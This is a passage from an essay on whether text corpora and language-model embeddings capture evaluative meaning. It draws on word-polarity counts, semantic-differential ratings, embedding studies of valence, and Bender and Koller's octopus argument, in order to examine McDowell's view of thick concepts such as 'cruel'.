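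Turney and Littman tested the score on 3,596 adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs from the General Inquirer, a word list that researchers had labelled by hand. The sign of the score was correct for 82.84% of the words. Calling every word negative would have been correct for 55%. Accuracy was 95% for the half of the words with the strongest scores. It was 87.13% on Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown's adjectives, though the two methods are hard to compare because Turney and Littman had thousands of times as much text.

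The program was much less accurate with less text. With the same seeds but only about two billion words of web pages, its accuracy on the General Inquirer words fell to 76%, and with a collection of 10 million words it fell to 61%. A ten-word window is too narrow for a collection that small, but widening it didn't close the gap. Since the seeds were the same each time, the additional information that made the program more accurate with larger collections must have come from the text.

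Turney and Littman also tried a version of the score that is closer to Harris's idea. It compares the contexts in which two words occur instead of counting how often they occur near each other. "Good" and "bad" occur in very similar contexts, but the score subtracts a word's similarity to the negative seeds from its similarity to the positive ones. The contexts they share, such as descriptions of films, therefore largely cancel out, leaving the differences. On the 10-million-word collection, this version was correct for 65% of the words, slightly more than the other version.

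Both versions score a word by its usual associations, which can differ from how a particular writer uses it. Turney and Littman note that "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but may be praise for a film's plot. When they averaged the scores of the words in bank reviews, their method counted one critical sentence as praise. The reviewer had recommended the bank only to people who enjoy a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in their pockets, and "warm" has a strongly positive score.

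### Telling "honest" from "sunny"

Another difficulty is that a favourable word may not evaluate anything, as the example of "sunshine" showed. The General Inquirer's positive words include "absorbent". Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, call words like "sunny" value-associated. They report that a standard dictionary of word sentiment gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score, +0.76, and "moldy" and "rude" the same score, −0.71. Sorting words into favourable and unfavourable therefore doesn't separate evaluations from descriptions of things that people like or dislike.

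They proposed to separate them by counting two small words. "Truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" rather odd, so they suspected that "truly" and "really" tend to emphasize an evaluation. They chose 45 adjectives and looked them up in a large corpus of contemporary American English. For each adjective they calculated how often "truly" came before it, divided this by the average for all 45, did the same for "really", and took the mean of the two results. "Truly" comes before "cruel" 0.40 times per thousand uses, against an average of 0.84, and "really" comes before it 3.57 times, against an average of 5.60. The score for "cruel" is therefore

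(0.40 / 0.84 + 3.57 / 5.60) / 2 ≈ 0.56.

An adjective with average figures for both words would score 1. The groups differed considerably:

| Group | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, awful | 2.31 |
| Thick, non-moral | beautiful, boring | 1.75 |
| Thick, moral | honest, cruel | 0.99 |
| Value-associated | sunny, empty | 0.25 |
| Descriptive | narrow, wooden | 0.22 |

Reuter and colleagues found no such pattern when they counted "very" in the same way, so the difference is not simply that people intensify evaluative words more. Writers put "very" before "narrow" about twice as often as before "honest", relative to how often they use each word. The researchers also checked six of the adjectives on Reddit. Some scores changed a good deal there ("generous" rose from 0.63 to 1.51), but the four evaluative adjectives still scored higher than "empty" and "short".

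To test how well the scores separate evaluative adjectives (thin and thick) from the rest, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts an adjective's class from its score. Excluding "awful" and "disgusting", whose scores were unusually high, the model classified 39 of 43 adjectives correctly (90.7%). Calling every adjective evaluative would have been correct for 55.8%. The paper reports no separate set of test words, so the model's accuracy might be lower for new adjectives.

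The four mistakes were "cruel" and "friendly", which the model classed as non-evaluative, and "rich" and "loud", which it classed as evaluative. The error on "cruel" is awkward because the word is among the most familiar thick terms in philosophy, but it was a narrow miss. "Cruel" scored 0.56 and "rich" scored 0.57, and the model's dividing line fell between them. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people often use "friendly" without much evaluative force, and that "truly rich" may only mean that someone meets a very high standard of wealth. In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen reports experiments with Reuter in which people found it easier to take back the evaluation in a positive thick term than in a negative one. This may also be relevant to "friendly", though it would not explain "cruel".

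The scores are much worse at finer distinctions. When the researchers had a model sort adjectives into all five groups, it placed only 53.5% correctly and put most of the thin terms with the non-moral thick ones. So we can tell fairly well from the counts whether an adjective evaluates, but not how much it also describes.

It is also possible that "truly" and "really" indicate something other than evaluation. Reuter and colleagues applied their model to several words whose status philosophers dispute. It put the probability of being evaluative at almost 100% for "happy", 76% for "afraid" and only 8% for "lewd". The researchers point to evidence that moral considerations affect when people apply emotion words. But someone who writes "I was really afraid" may only be reporting a strong feeling. If "really" often emphasizes strong feelings, it would be common before "happy" and "afraid" whether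 or not these words are evaluative.

### What the researchers had to know

Turney and Littman gave their program fourteen seed words they had already sorted into positive and negative, but no definition of praise. They accept that the seed words could be called labelled training examples, though they prefer to say that the words define what the score measures. Either way, the researchers supplied the evaluative knowledge. Swapping the two lists would have reversed the sign of every score. With seed words for strength and weakness, the same arithmetic would have measured how closely each word was associated with strength, which is one of the extensions they suggest.

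Choosing the seeds also took more than knowing which words are positive. The method did much worse when Turney and Littman replaced their seeds with other words from the General Inquirer that had the same polarity and about the same frequency. The replacements included "pick" and "capital", which are negative only in phrases such as "pick on your brother" and "capital offense". Even so, the program was given the polarity of only fourteen well-chosen words, rather than 3,596. It had no label for "cruel" or "generous" and had to infer their polarity from what other people had written.

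Grouping adjectives by conjunctions requires less help. The rule is that "and" joins like with like and "but" joins opposites, and one can apply it without knowing what any adjective means. But Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown did use evaluative knowledge. They included only adjectives that they judged to be positive or negative, and their statistical model learned from adjectives they had labelled to predict whether two adjectives matched or differed in polarity. The frequency rule then identified the positive group without any seeds, but someone had to know which adjectives were positive to discover that positive ones are more common.

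Reuter and colleagues used their own judgment and the philosophical literature to sort most of their adjectives into categories in advance, and they needed these categories to fit their model. But they also ran a program that grouped the adjectives by score alone. One of its three groups contained only non-evaluative adjectives. The other two contained all the evaluative ones, including "cruel" and "friendly", plus two non-evaluative ones, "rich" and "loud". The program could not identify which groups were evaluative.

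A clerk who understood no English adjectives could combine these methods. He could use "truly" and "really" to find the adjectives that probably evaluate, use "and" and "but" to divide them into two groups, and mark the more frequent group as praise. He would make mistakes, but he would probably do far better than chance. This shows that text contains evaluative information and that someone can sort words by it merely by counting. It does not show that the clerk could have written his own instructions, because the people who chose what he should count already understood praise and blame. It also leaves open what his success would mean for McDowell's outsider.

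Nobody gives a language model such instructions, but the patterns the clerk counts also help it predict the next word. After "The new warden was corrupt and", the next word is more likely to be "brutal" than "kind", so a model that has learned this will have a lower loss on average.

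## Do embeddings recover the evaluative dimension that people's ratings show?

A language model could learn that "brutal" is more likely than "kind" after "corrupt and" as one of many separate facts about pairs of words. It could also place all such words on a common scale from bad to good, which would help it predict combinations that weren't in its training data. In the 1950s, psychologists found such a scale in people's ratings of words. If a model has a similar scale, the simplest place to look for it is in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens.

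### The semantic differential

Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum set out the psychologists' method, the semantic differential, in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). Respondents rate a word such as "winter" on many scales, each running between two opposite adjectives, such as warm–cold, soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. Winter is not literally soft or hard, so respondents have to go by what they associate with the word.

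Her answers on one scale help to predict her answers on others. In these invented ratings, −3 stands for the first adjective and +3 for the second:

| | bad–good | cruel–kind | weak–strong | small–large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | +2 | +2 | −2 | −3 |
| hero | +3 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| thug | −3 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| coward | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Across the four words, the bad–good and cruel–kind ratings have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. Weak–strong and small–large have a correlation of 0.88. But neither of the first two scales has a correlation above 0.2 with either of the last two, so two ratings could replace each word's four with little loss of information.

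Factor analysis does the same for much larger tables. It finds clusters of items whose answers correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest, and treats each cluster as the expression of one underlying dimension, or factor (Yanitski and Westbury 2026, *semanticfa*). An item's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor. The method does not name the factors, so in the example a researcher would have to look at the scales and decide to call one factor "evaluation" and the other "strength".

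Using hundreds of words and dozens of rating scales, Osgood and later researchers kept finding the same three factors in many countries and cultural groups: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Psychologists who study emotion use three similar dimensions: valence, dominance and arousal. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) treats these as roughly equivalent to evaluation, potency and activity, respectively. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant, favourable or unfavourable, a word's associations are.

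### Building the same scales from embeddings

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested whether the embeddings of language models have this structure. The human ratings came from a recent survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers dropped 12 of the scales and 59 words that the models split into several tokens, which left 28 scales and 301 words.

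For the models, they had to find a direction in the embeddings for each scale. They chose ten pairs of opposites for it, such as "kind" and "cruel". For each pair they subtracted one embedding from the other and divided the result by its length, so that no pair would dominate merely because its two words lay far apart. The direction for scale f is the average of the results:

d_f = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖,

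where aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the embeddings of the two words in pair j, and N is 10. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and d_f.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "kind" at (5, 4), "cruel" at (1, 1), "gentle" at (3, 5) and "brutal" at (0, 1). Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" gives (4, 3), and subtracting "brutal" from "gentle" gives (3, 4). Dividing each difference by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which average to (0.7, 0.7). A word's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and this average, so "nurse" at (3, 1) scores 0.89 and "thief" at (1, −3) scores −0.45. Averaging over several pairs reduces the influence of quirks of individual words, such as "kind" also meaning "sort".

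The main tests used three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The correlation between the embedding scores and people's ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the rating scale, so the embeddings account for roughly a tenth to a half of the variation in the ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong match, given how noisy such ratings are. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

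They then compared how the 28 scales relate to one another. Each of the 378 pairs of scales has one correlation in the survey and another in the embedding scores. For the medium-sized Gemma model, these two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82. The figure was 0.73 when the researchers computed the embedding scores for the model's whole vocabulary instead of the 301 words. So if people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, the model's scores for softness and kindness tend to correlate too.

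Finally, they applied principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to both tables. It finds the weighted sum of the scales that varies most from word to word, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Three components kept between 40% and 55% of the variance in the embedding scores. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three components would have kept about 11%. These are the scales and words that stood out on each:

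| Component | People's ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| First | bad–good, sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | bad–good |
| Second | passive–active, slow–fast; "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | blank–colorful, bland–savory; "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "charming" |
| Third | "plain" and "chair" against "tornado" and "puppies" | excited–calm, fast–slow; "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

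Evaluation is the closest match between the models and the survey. Bad–good had the highest loading on the first component in all three Gemma models. In the survey, it shared the highest loading with sick–healthy. The second component is a poor match for potency, and Kozlowski and colleagues think "vibrancy" describes it better. The third is close to activity.

### Two interventions

These correlations would exist even if the model never used the directions for anything. To find out whether it does, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the embeddings and observed what the model then wrote. They asked it whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and supplied the beginning of an answer so that the next word should be one of the two. The measure was

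P(kind) / (P(kind) + P(cruel)),

which they averaged over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of presentation. They then moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", by 35% of its length, and asked again. The model became more likely to associate winter with kindness, although nobody had changed anything along the kind–cruel direction on purpose.

Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew as the two directions aligned more closely. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted each other's answers by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller but still clear in the larger models. These results are better evidence than the correlations that the directions matter to how the model works.

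Some of the overlap helps the scores match people's ratings, though overlaps can also arise because a model has to fit many features into a limited list of numbers. Some engineers remove overlaps by "whitening", which rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and different directions no longer correlate. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%. Whitening changes every direction at once, so the drop does not show how much of the help came from the overlap between evaluative scales in particular.

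### Choices that shaped the result

As with Turney and Littman's seed words, the people who built the directions used their own knowledge of which words were good or bad. The text determined where "thief" lay relative to the chosen pairs, but not which direction to look for.

The choice of scales also affects the components. Evaluation is likely to be the first component if a questionnaire consists mainly of scales such as kind–cruel, wise–foolish and beautiful–ugly, but might not be if the scales are about colours and textures. This limits what we can infer from the order of the components, though it doesn't explain why the correlations in the embeddings resemble those in the survey.

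The researchers dropped the deserving–undeserving scale because they could not find enough pairs of opposites to build its direction. That scale would have come closer to measuring blame than bad–good does, since a thief and a tornado may both score badly on bad–good, but only the thief can deserve punishment.

The Gemma models were also instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them on sample answers. The result therefore does not isolate what the models learned from ordinary text. A model might arrange words by pleasantness because its developers trained it to be pleasant.

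### Valence without instruction tuning

Older word vectors avoid this last problem. GloVe, published in 2014, is computed from how often words occur near one another and was not trained to answer questions. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) used a version built from Common Crawl web pages to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English words for valence, arousal and dominance. The method compresses each word's 300 numbers to a smaller set and finds the weights that best predict the ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal.

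This study used people's ratings to find the direction, so people again supplied the knowledge of what counts as pleasant. But the fit is very unlikely to be an accident, because it used only 18 weights for valence across thousands of words. Counts of neighbouring words on the web contain enough information to reconstruct much of people's valence ratings, without any sample answers or preference data.

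Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, reports evidence from a more modern model, the base version of Gemma 2 27B. He ran the model on 205,200 short stories, each written to convey one of 171 emotions. He checked a sample of 300 stories by hand, and none named the emotion it was meant to convey. For each emotion, he averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the stories. He also removed patterns that dominated the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues.

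The largest component of the resulting vectors correlated at 0.72 with people's valence ratings for the 45 emotions that had them. The analysis did not start from a pair of opposites or from ratings, and the ratings were used only afterwards to identify what the component measured. This partly answers the worry that researchers find a good–bad direction because they construct one, though sorting the stories by emotion already required some human knowledge.

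A second paper compares base and tuned versions directly. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the same procedure to three sizes of Gemma 2:

| Size | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Tuning raised these correlations with valence ratings by 0.056 on average, well below the 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The correlations rose at every model size, so tuning may sharpen the valence dimension a little, but most of it is there before tuning. The 27B model gives the cleanest comparison because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one.

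Hollowell also repeated the analysis with the embeddings alone, before later layers combine information from different words. The correlation with valence was about 0.5 in all six models, while the correlation with arousal was indistinguishable from chance. However, valence was not the most prominent pattern. In the 2B and 9B models, its correlation with the largest component was close to zero until Hollowell removed the patterns that dominate neutral text.

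Claude Sonnet 4.5, an instruction-tuned model, wrote all the stories. If it used similar words in stories about joy and gratitude, and different ones in stories about bitterness, its wording would push the emotions into favourable and unfavourable groups. Hollowell therefore limits the claim to how base Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. Plisiecki's study of GloVe doesn't have this problem, because it used single words. Because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses, together they make it very likely that a valence dimension comes from ordinary text and does not depend on later training.

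### Where the match breaks down

The way models represent this dimension can vary between models and between layers of the same model. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for valence at each layer of two instruction-tuned models. The highest correlations with people's ratings were 0.83 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 for Apertus 8B. But in Gemma valence was strong in the early layers and then faded, while in Apertus it was almost absent from the first half of the network. The direction that best matched the ratings also changed from one layer to another.

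The valence direction can even depend on when one measures it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) compares directions fitted while a model anticipates an outcome with directions fitted after the outcome. The cosine similarity between them was 0.86 in a Gemma model but only 0.25 in Qwen3-8B, so in Qwen3-8B "the valence direction" could refer to either of two rather different directions.

Similarity in wording also does not always match similarity in people's responses. Yanitski and Westbury analysed a personality questionnaire with a model that produces one embedding for each sentence. People who agree with some of its statements tend to disagree with their opposites. Yet these opposite statements had an average similarity of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for statements about different personality traits. The difficulty with "good" and "bad" in raw counts therefore persists in some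 modern embeddings. Yanitski and Westbury also cite research on psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the wording. One likely reason is that people have these symptoms together but don't describe them in similar terms.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a gap more closely related to evaluation. People and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including emotion, which ran from very negative to very positive. The researchers then tested how well each set of ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Both explained part of the match, but people and models differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models came closer to the human pattern.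 The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the leading models, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Pleasant, good and morally good

Even if embeddings matched people's valence ratings perfectly, that would not amount to matching their moral judgements. In Plisiecki's GloVe analysis, the favourable end of the valence direction included words for beauty, such as "stunning" and "exquisite", and words for celebration and inspiration. The unfavourable end included words for crime and threat, such as "criminal" and "violent", and words for condemnation, such as "heinous" and "vile". The same direction therefore separates a fine sunset from a dull one and a kind act from a vicious one. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, the sick–healthy scale was among those most closely tied to the first component, even though people don't deserve blame for being sick.

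People can morally approve of an unpleasant emotion and disapprove of a pleasant one. Most people think better of a bully who feels remorse, though remorse is unpleasant, and worse of someone who gloats, though gloating is enjoyable. A learner who knew only the valence of the two words could not tell that an apology should express remorse.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about very good or very bad actions, such as donating a kidney or selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In several open models, morality affected the grammar ratings. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to +10, the model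 rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water in villages at 9.29.

Morality also interfered with price estimates. The researchers added an object to each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked how much it was worth. Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the scene and at most 0.30 with actual retail prices. Morality did not affect the large closed models' judgments of grammar in this way, though it did affect some smaller ones' price estimates. Moral ratings were accurate throughout, with correlations of 0.9 or more with people's ratings for the models in the main comparison. The interference ran only from morality to the other kinds of value.

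Cho and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models and found the overlap in both. They suspect it comes from text in which people use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike. If that is right, the models learned how people praise things, but some of them failed to separate the kinds of praise. The study did not test this explanation by changing the training text.

### From a position on a scale to the use of a word

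A word's score on a good–bad scale also gives very little information about what the word applies to. "Cruel", "stingy" and "cowardly" could all have the same unfavourable score, and someone who knew only that score could not tell whether "cruel" describes a man who refuses to buy a round of drinks. Scores for potency and activity would help a little, since a cruel person may seem stronger than a cowardly one. But the three components leave out about half of the variation between words on the 28 scales, and those scales cover only a small part of what an embedding contains.

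Using all the numbers in the embedding would preserve many more distinctions, but only distinctions between words. To judge whether a dentist or a torturer is cruel, a model has to relate the word "cruel" to what each person did and why. It needs its later layers for this, because a token's embedding is the same in every context. The correlations with word ratings don't measure that ability.

This matters for McDowell's argument because he claimed that an outsider would fail to apply a word to new cases, not that he would fail to recognize it as a term of praise. A visitor to the village could notice in an afternoon that people smile when they use their word for generosity and frown when they use their word for cruelty. He could then rate both words correctly from bad to good and still misjudge the merchant and his feast.

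### Does a good–bad axis support the two-part analysis?

The noncognitivists' two-part analysis splits a thick term into a description and an attitude. An embedding seems to invite the same treatment. If g is a good–bad direction of length 1, we can write the embedding w of any word as

w = (w · g) g + r,

where the first part lies along g and r is whatever remains. For "cruel", the first part would represent disapproval and r would represent the description.

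But the equation holds for every word and every direction, because any list of numbers can be split this way. One can also split "cruel" into a part along hot–cold and a remainder, and nobody would conclude that the meaning of "cruel" consists of a temperature plus something else.

There is good reason to think that r, which is what remains after the good–bad part is removed, still contains evaluation. Many pairs of Kozlowski and colleagues' directions had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. If kind–cruel has a similarity of 0.3 with bad–good, then its component along bad–good is only 0.3 of its length, and its component at right angles is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. Removing the good–bad part of "cruel" would therefore leave nearly all of what distinguishes cruelty from kindness, and that distinction is evaluative too.

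An experiment by Cho and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built a moral direction from sentences about good and bad actions, then reversed the model's internal activity along that direction, because removing it had not given reliable results. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The direction clearly mattered, but the model could still tell good actions from bad ones fairly well, so it must also have relied on information outside that direction.

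Defenders and critics of the two-part analysis would both expect a general good–bad dimension. Defenders hold that "cruel", "rude" and "stingy" all contain the same disapproval, and critics agree that calling someone cruel presents him as bad. But critics deny that ignoring the badness leaves a description that picks out the cruel acts. Testing this would require checking whether r, or some other part of a model that carries no evaluation, is enough to sort new acts into cruel ones and others. None of these studies attempted it.

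### Two meanings of "entanglement"

Kozlowski and colleagues call their overlapping directions "entangled", and Cho and colleagues use the same word for the overlap between kinds of value. Philosophers also say that fact and value are entangled in thick concepts, and McDowell's argument concerns whether one can disentangle them. Because the word is the same, readers may be tempted to treat the geometry as evidence for the philosophical claim.

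Two directions in a vector space are entangled to the extent that they are not at right angles. Soft–hard and kind–cruel may be entangled in this sense because people associate softness with kindness. But the two ideas are easy to separate, however strongly their associations correlate. Anyone can understand "soft" without the idea of kindness, and nobody thinks that a soft pillow is kind.

A direction for tact could instead be at right angles to every descriptive direction anyone has tried. That would support shapelessness, because it is roughly what one would expect if no descriptive feature unites tactful acts. If scores on descriptive scales predicted tactfulness very well, that would favour the view that the concept can be disentangled into descriptive and evaluative parts. So a strong correlation between a descriptive direction and an evaluative one is, if anything, weak evidence against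 McDowell.

Geometric entanglement also depends on the coordinates. A transformation of the space can put any two directions at right angles unless they lie along the same line, which is why engineers can remove overlap by whitening. But the way the word "cruel" is represented does not affect whether someone could learn what it applies to without grasping why people condemn cruelty.

The overlaps that Cho and colleagues found were mistakes, and the models became more accurate about grammar and prices when the researchers interfered with the moral direction. Someone who calls a sentence ungrammatical because it reports a cruelty does not understand the word "ungrammatical". But in McDowell's view, people can understand "cruel" perfectly well even if they have to rely on their sense of what is bad to say which acts are cruel.

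## Does a model that sees only tokens receive only descriptive facts?

Before the sentence "It was cruel of the guard to mock the frightened boy" reaches a language model, software replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. "Cruel" might be number 16,942. What arrives is a row of numbers, without the guard, the boy or the writer's indignation. So someone could accept that a corpus is full of praise and blame, and still deny that any of it gets through to the model:

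1. The only thing in a corpus that can affect a model's weights is which tokens occur in which order.
2. Facts about which tokens occur in which order are non-evaluative.
3. Therefore all the evidence that a model gets from a corpus is descriptive.

This token-level objection is the best argument for calling the data descriptive. It doesn't depend on what the sentences mean to readers, so counting the reviews and obituaries in the data doesn't refute it.

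Suppose we renumbered the whole list of tokens before training, so that "cruel" got the old number of "teapot", "teapot" got that of "seldom", and so on. Apart from differences due to the random values with which training starts, the model would learn the same patterns under different numbers. The word "cruel" therefore affects the model only through where it appears among other tokens.

But the objection applies to ordinary description as well as evaluation. "It rained on Tuesday" also reaches the model as numbers, and facts about the order of those numbers are not facts about the weather. McDowell's outsider knew what the villagers did, and had to guess which of their actions they would call generous. If the objection is right, a model has no information about what anyone did, so it would have the same difficulty with "rain" as with "cruel".

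### Form without meaning

The best-known argument of this general kind comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The slides of their talk, which the University of Washington's *Neural language models* reproduces, define form as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs. Meaning is a relation between form and something external to language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents (what speakers are trying to get across), then meaning is a set of pairs,

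M ⊆ E × I,

and understanding an expression in a context means recovering the intent that goes with it. A corpus lists expressions without their intents.

Bender and Koller compare this to training a model on all the well-formed Java code on a public website, but never on what the programs do when they run. It would then be unfair to test the model by asking for the result of running a program, because the training data leave out what the computer is supposed to do with the code.

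In their more famous example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts off one of them and answers in his place. It copes with small talk about sunsets. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only a stick. In the slides, GPT-2 generates the octopus's replies, one of which is "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus has not learned meaning, because it had no access to the outside world, where it could have formed and tested guesses about what people intend.

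Current models give sensible advice about bears. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, even GPT-3 could do so with some coaxing, but this doesn't refute the argument because the bear was only an illustration. Bender said it was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a version in which the islanders never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

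*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning is a relation between language and a non-linguistic reality, a system that encounters the world only through language cannot grasp what words mean. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. The octopus may have no access to reference, but a model's representations arguably carry something like sense.

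Evaluative words fit Bender and Koller's picture less well than "coconut" does. What people do with coconuts happens outside the messages about them, but when one person writes to another, "You were cruel to her", much of what follows is also in writing. The other person denies it, pleads tiredness, apologizes or stops answering. The Java corpus contains no record of any program running, but a corpus of letters and online quarrels contains the results of many accusations. Those results reach a model as more tokens, so Bender and Koller could count them as more form. They would then have to accept that a good part of what people do with "cruel" happens within language.

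### Sound waves and ink

The token-level objection seems to prove too much. A child who hears "That was cruel" receives changes in air pressure, and facts about air pressure are non-evaluative too, so by the same reasoning all her evidence from speech is descriptive. So either no child has ever learned the word "cruel" from what people told her, or evidence that is descriptive in this sense can be enough to learn it.

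The same is true of anyone who learns from testimony. Most people who know that Antarctica is cold have never been there. They learned it from ink on paper or light from a screen. Although facts about the shapes of letters are not facts about ice, nobody thinks these people have evidence only about letters.

Even the prankster's renumbering has a counterpart in human learning. English children learn "cruel" where German children learn "grausam". If English speakers had always used the sound "teapot" for cruelty, their children would have learned that just as easily, so children don't learn anything about cruelty from the sound itself either.

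The objector can answer that some of a child's inputs can't be relabeled in this way. If every slap in her life had been swapped with a hug, she would have become a very different person. The prankster can renumber everything in a model's corpus without consequence, but with a child he could do this only to the words.

### What the child has besides words

The answer about slaps and hugs identifies real differences between a child and a model. People speak to the child herself. They correct her when she calls her brother cruel for beating her at cards, and pick her up when she cries. Other people have hurt her, and she minded it. Wittgenstein suggested in lectures on aesthetics that a child learns words such as "good" roughly as interjections, first about food, from adults who exaggerate their gestures and tones of voice. The word, he thought, replaces a smile or a gesture. By the time she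 reads "cruel" in a book, she has plenty of experience to connect it to.

Bender and Koller's slides cite research in which infants did not learn a language from television or radio alone. Infants learned words faster with more joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about infants, but it doesn't quite fit the claim that form lacks a connection to the world, because television shows scenes as well as words. It lacks a person who responds to the child. Millière and Buckner also note that models learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters, so a model may be able to use patterns that an infant could not.

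A thought experiment can separate differences in the data from differences in the learner. If someone trained a model on a recording of everything a child saw and heard for five years, anything the recording added to text would be a difference in the data, and anything the child had that the model still lacked would involve the learner.

| What the child has | Does the recording supply it? | Where the difference lies |
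|---|---|---|
| Faces, tones of voice and the scene in view | Yes | Data |
| People who speak to her | Only as speech to someone else | Data and learner |
| Correction of her own mistakes | Only as correction of someone else's | Data and learner |
| Comfort when she is upset | It shows comfort but comforts nobody | Mostly learner |
| Pain, pleasure and anger | No | Learner |

Developers can already supply much of what the first row lists, and they train many current models on images and sound. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* notes that Bender and Koller's argument doesn't support strong predictions about such models.

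Correction is harder to classify, because what a child hears depends on what she has just said. Next-token training also corrects a model, but in the same way whether the sentence is kind or vicious. Preference labels are closer to a parent's correction, because they can depend on the model's own answers. If the prankster swapped "preferred" and "rejected" throughout these labels, developers would get a different model.

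Feelings about an input belong to the learner, not to the input. If a letter from a bereaved mother moves one reader and leaves another indifferent, both have still read the same letter. Likewise, a slap described physically is as non-evaluative as ink, and it differs from a token because the child who is slapped minds it. If a model cannot learn what cruelty is because it has never minded anything, that is a reason to doubt the model, but not to call its training text descriptive.

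*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of communication and a desire to take part in it. In that respect, the octopus has more than a text-trained model does. The paper accepts that a model trained on text could not recognize a bear, but holds that it could in principle master language much as a person does.

### The writers chose where "cruel" recurs

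Winch holds that the participants' own standards determine which acts count as the same. Suppose an engineer fits every villager with sensors that log the positions of their arms and legs. The log covers every time one villager mocked or comforted another, but nothing in it marks two acts of mockery as the same kind of act.

In their letters, unlike in the log, the villagers have already grouped some acts under the word "cruel." They use it after stories about a starved dog, a mocked boy, and a girl whom nobody invited, because they judged these acts to be alike. If the shapelessness thesis is true, no one could group them together from the log without evaluative categories.

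The token list also classifies words by spelling, a cruder standard, so "kind" might have the same number in "a kind nurse" and "a kind of cheese". But the surrounding words usually distinguish such uses.

The fact that number 16,942 followed some other number is still non-evaluative. But it depends on evaluation in a way the log's figures do not, since the number appears where it does partly because people condemned things.

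A letter of rebuke is more than a trace of evaluation, because its writer condemned someone by writing it. Changing its words to numbers doesn't alter that, just as Morse code doesn't turn an insult into a neutral report. The token-level objector can treat a corpus as a trace from which one can infer that people have condemned things, much as one can infer from a worn stone step that people have climbed it. That is a fair description of token counts but a poor description of the letter, which was not a by-product of the condemnation.

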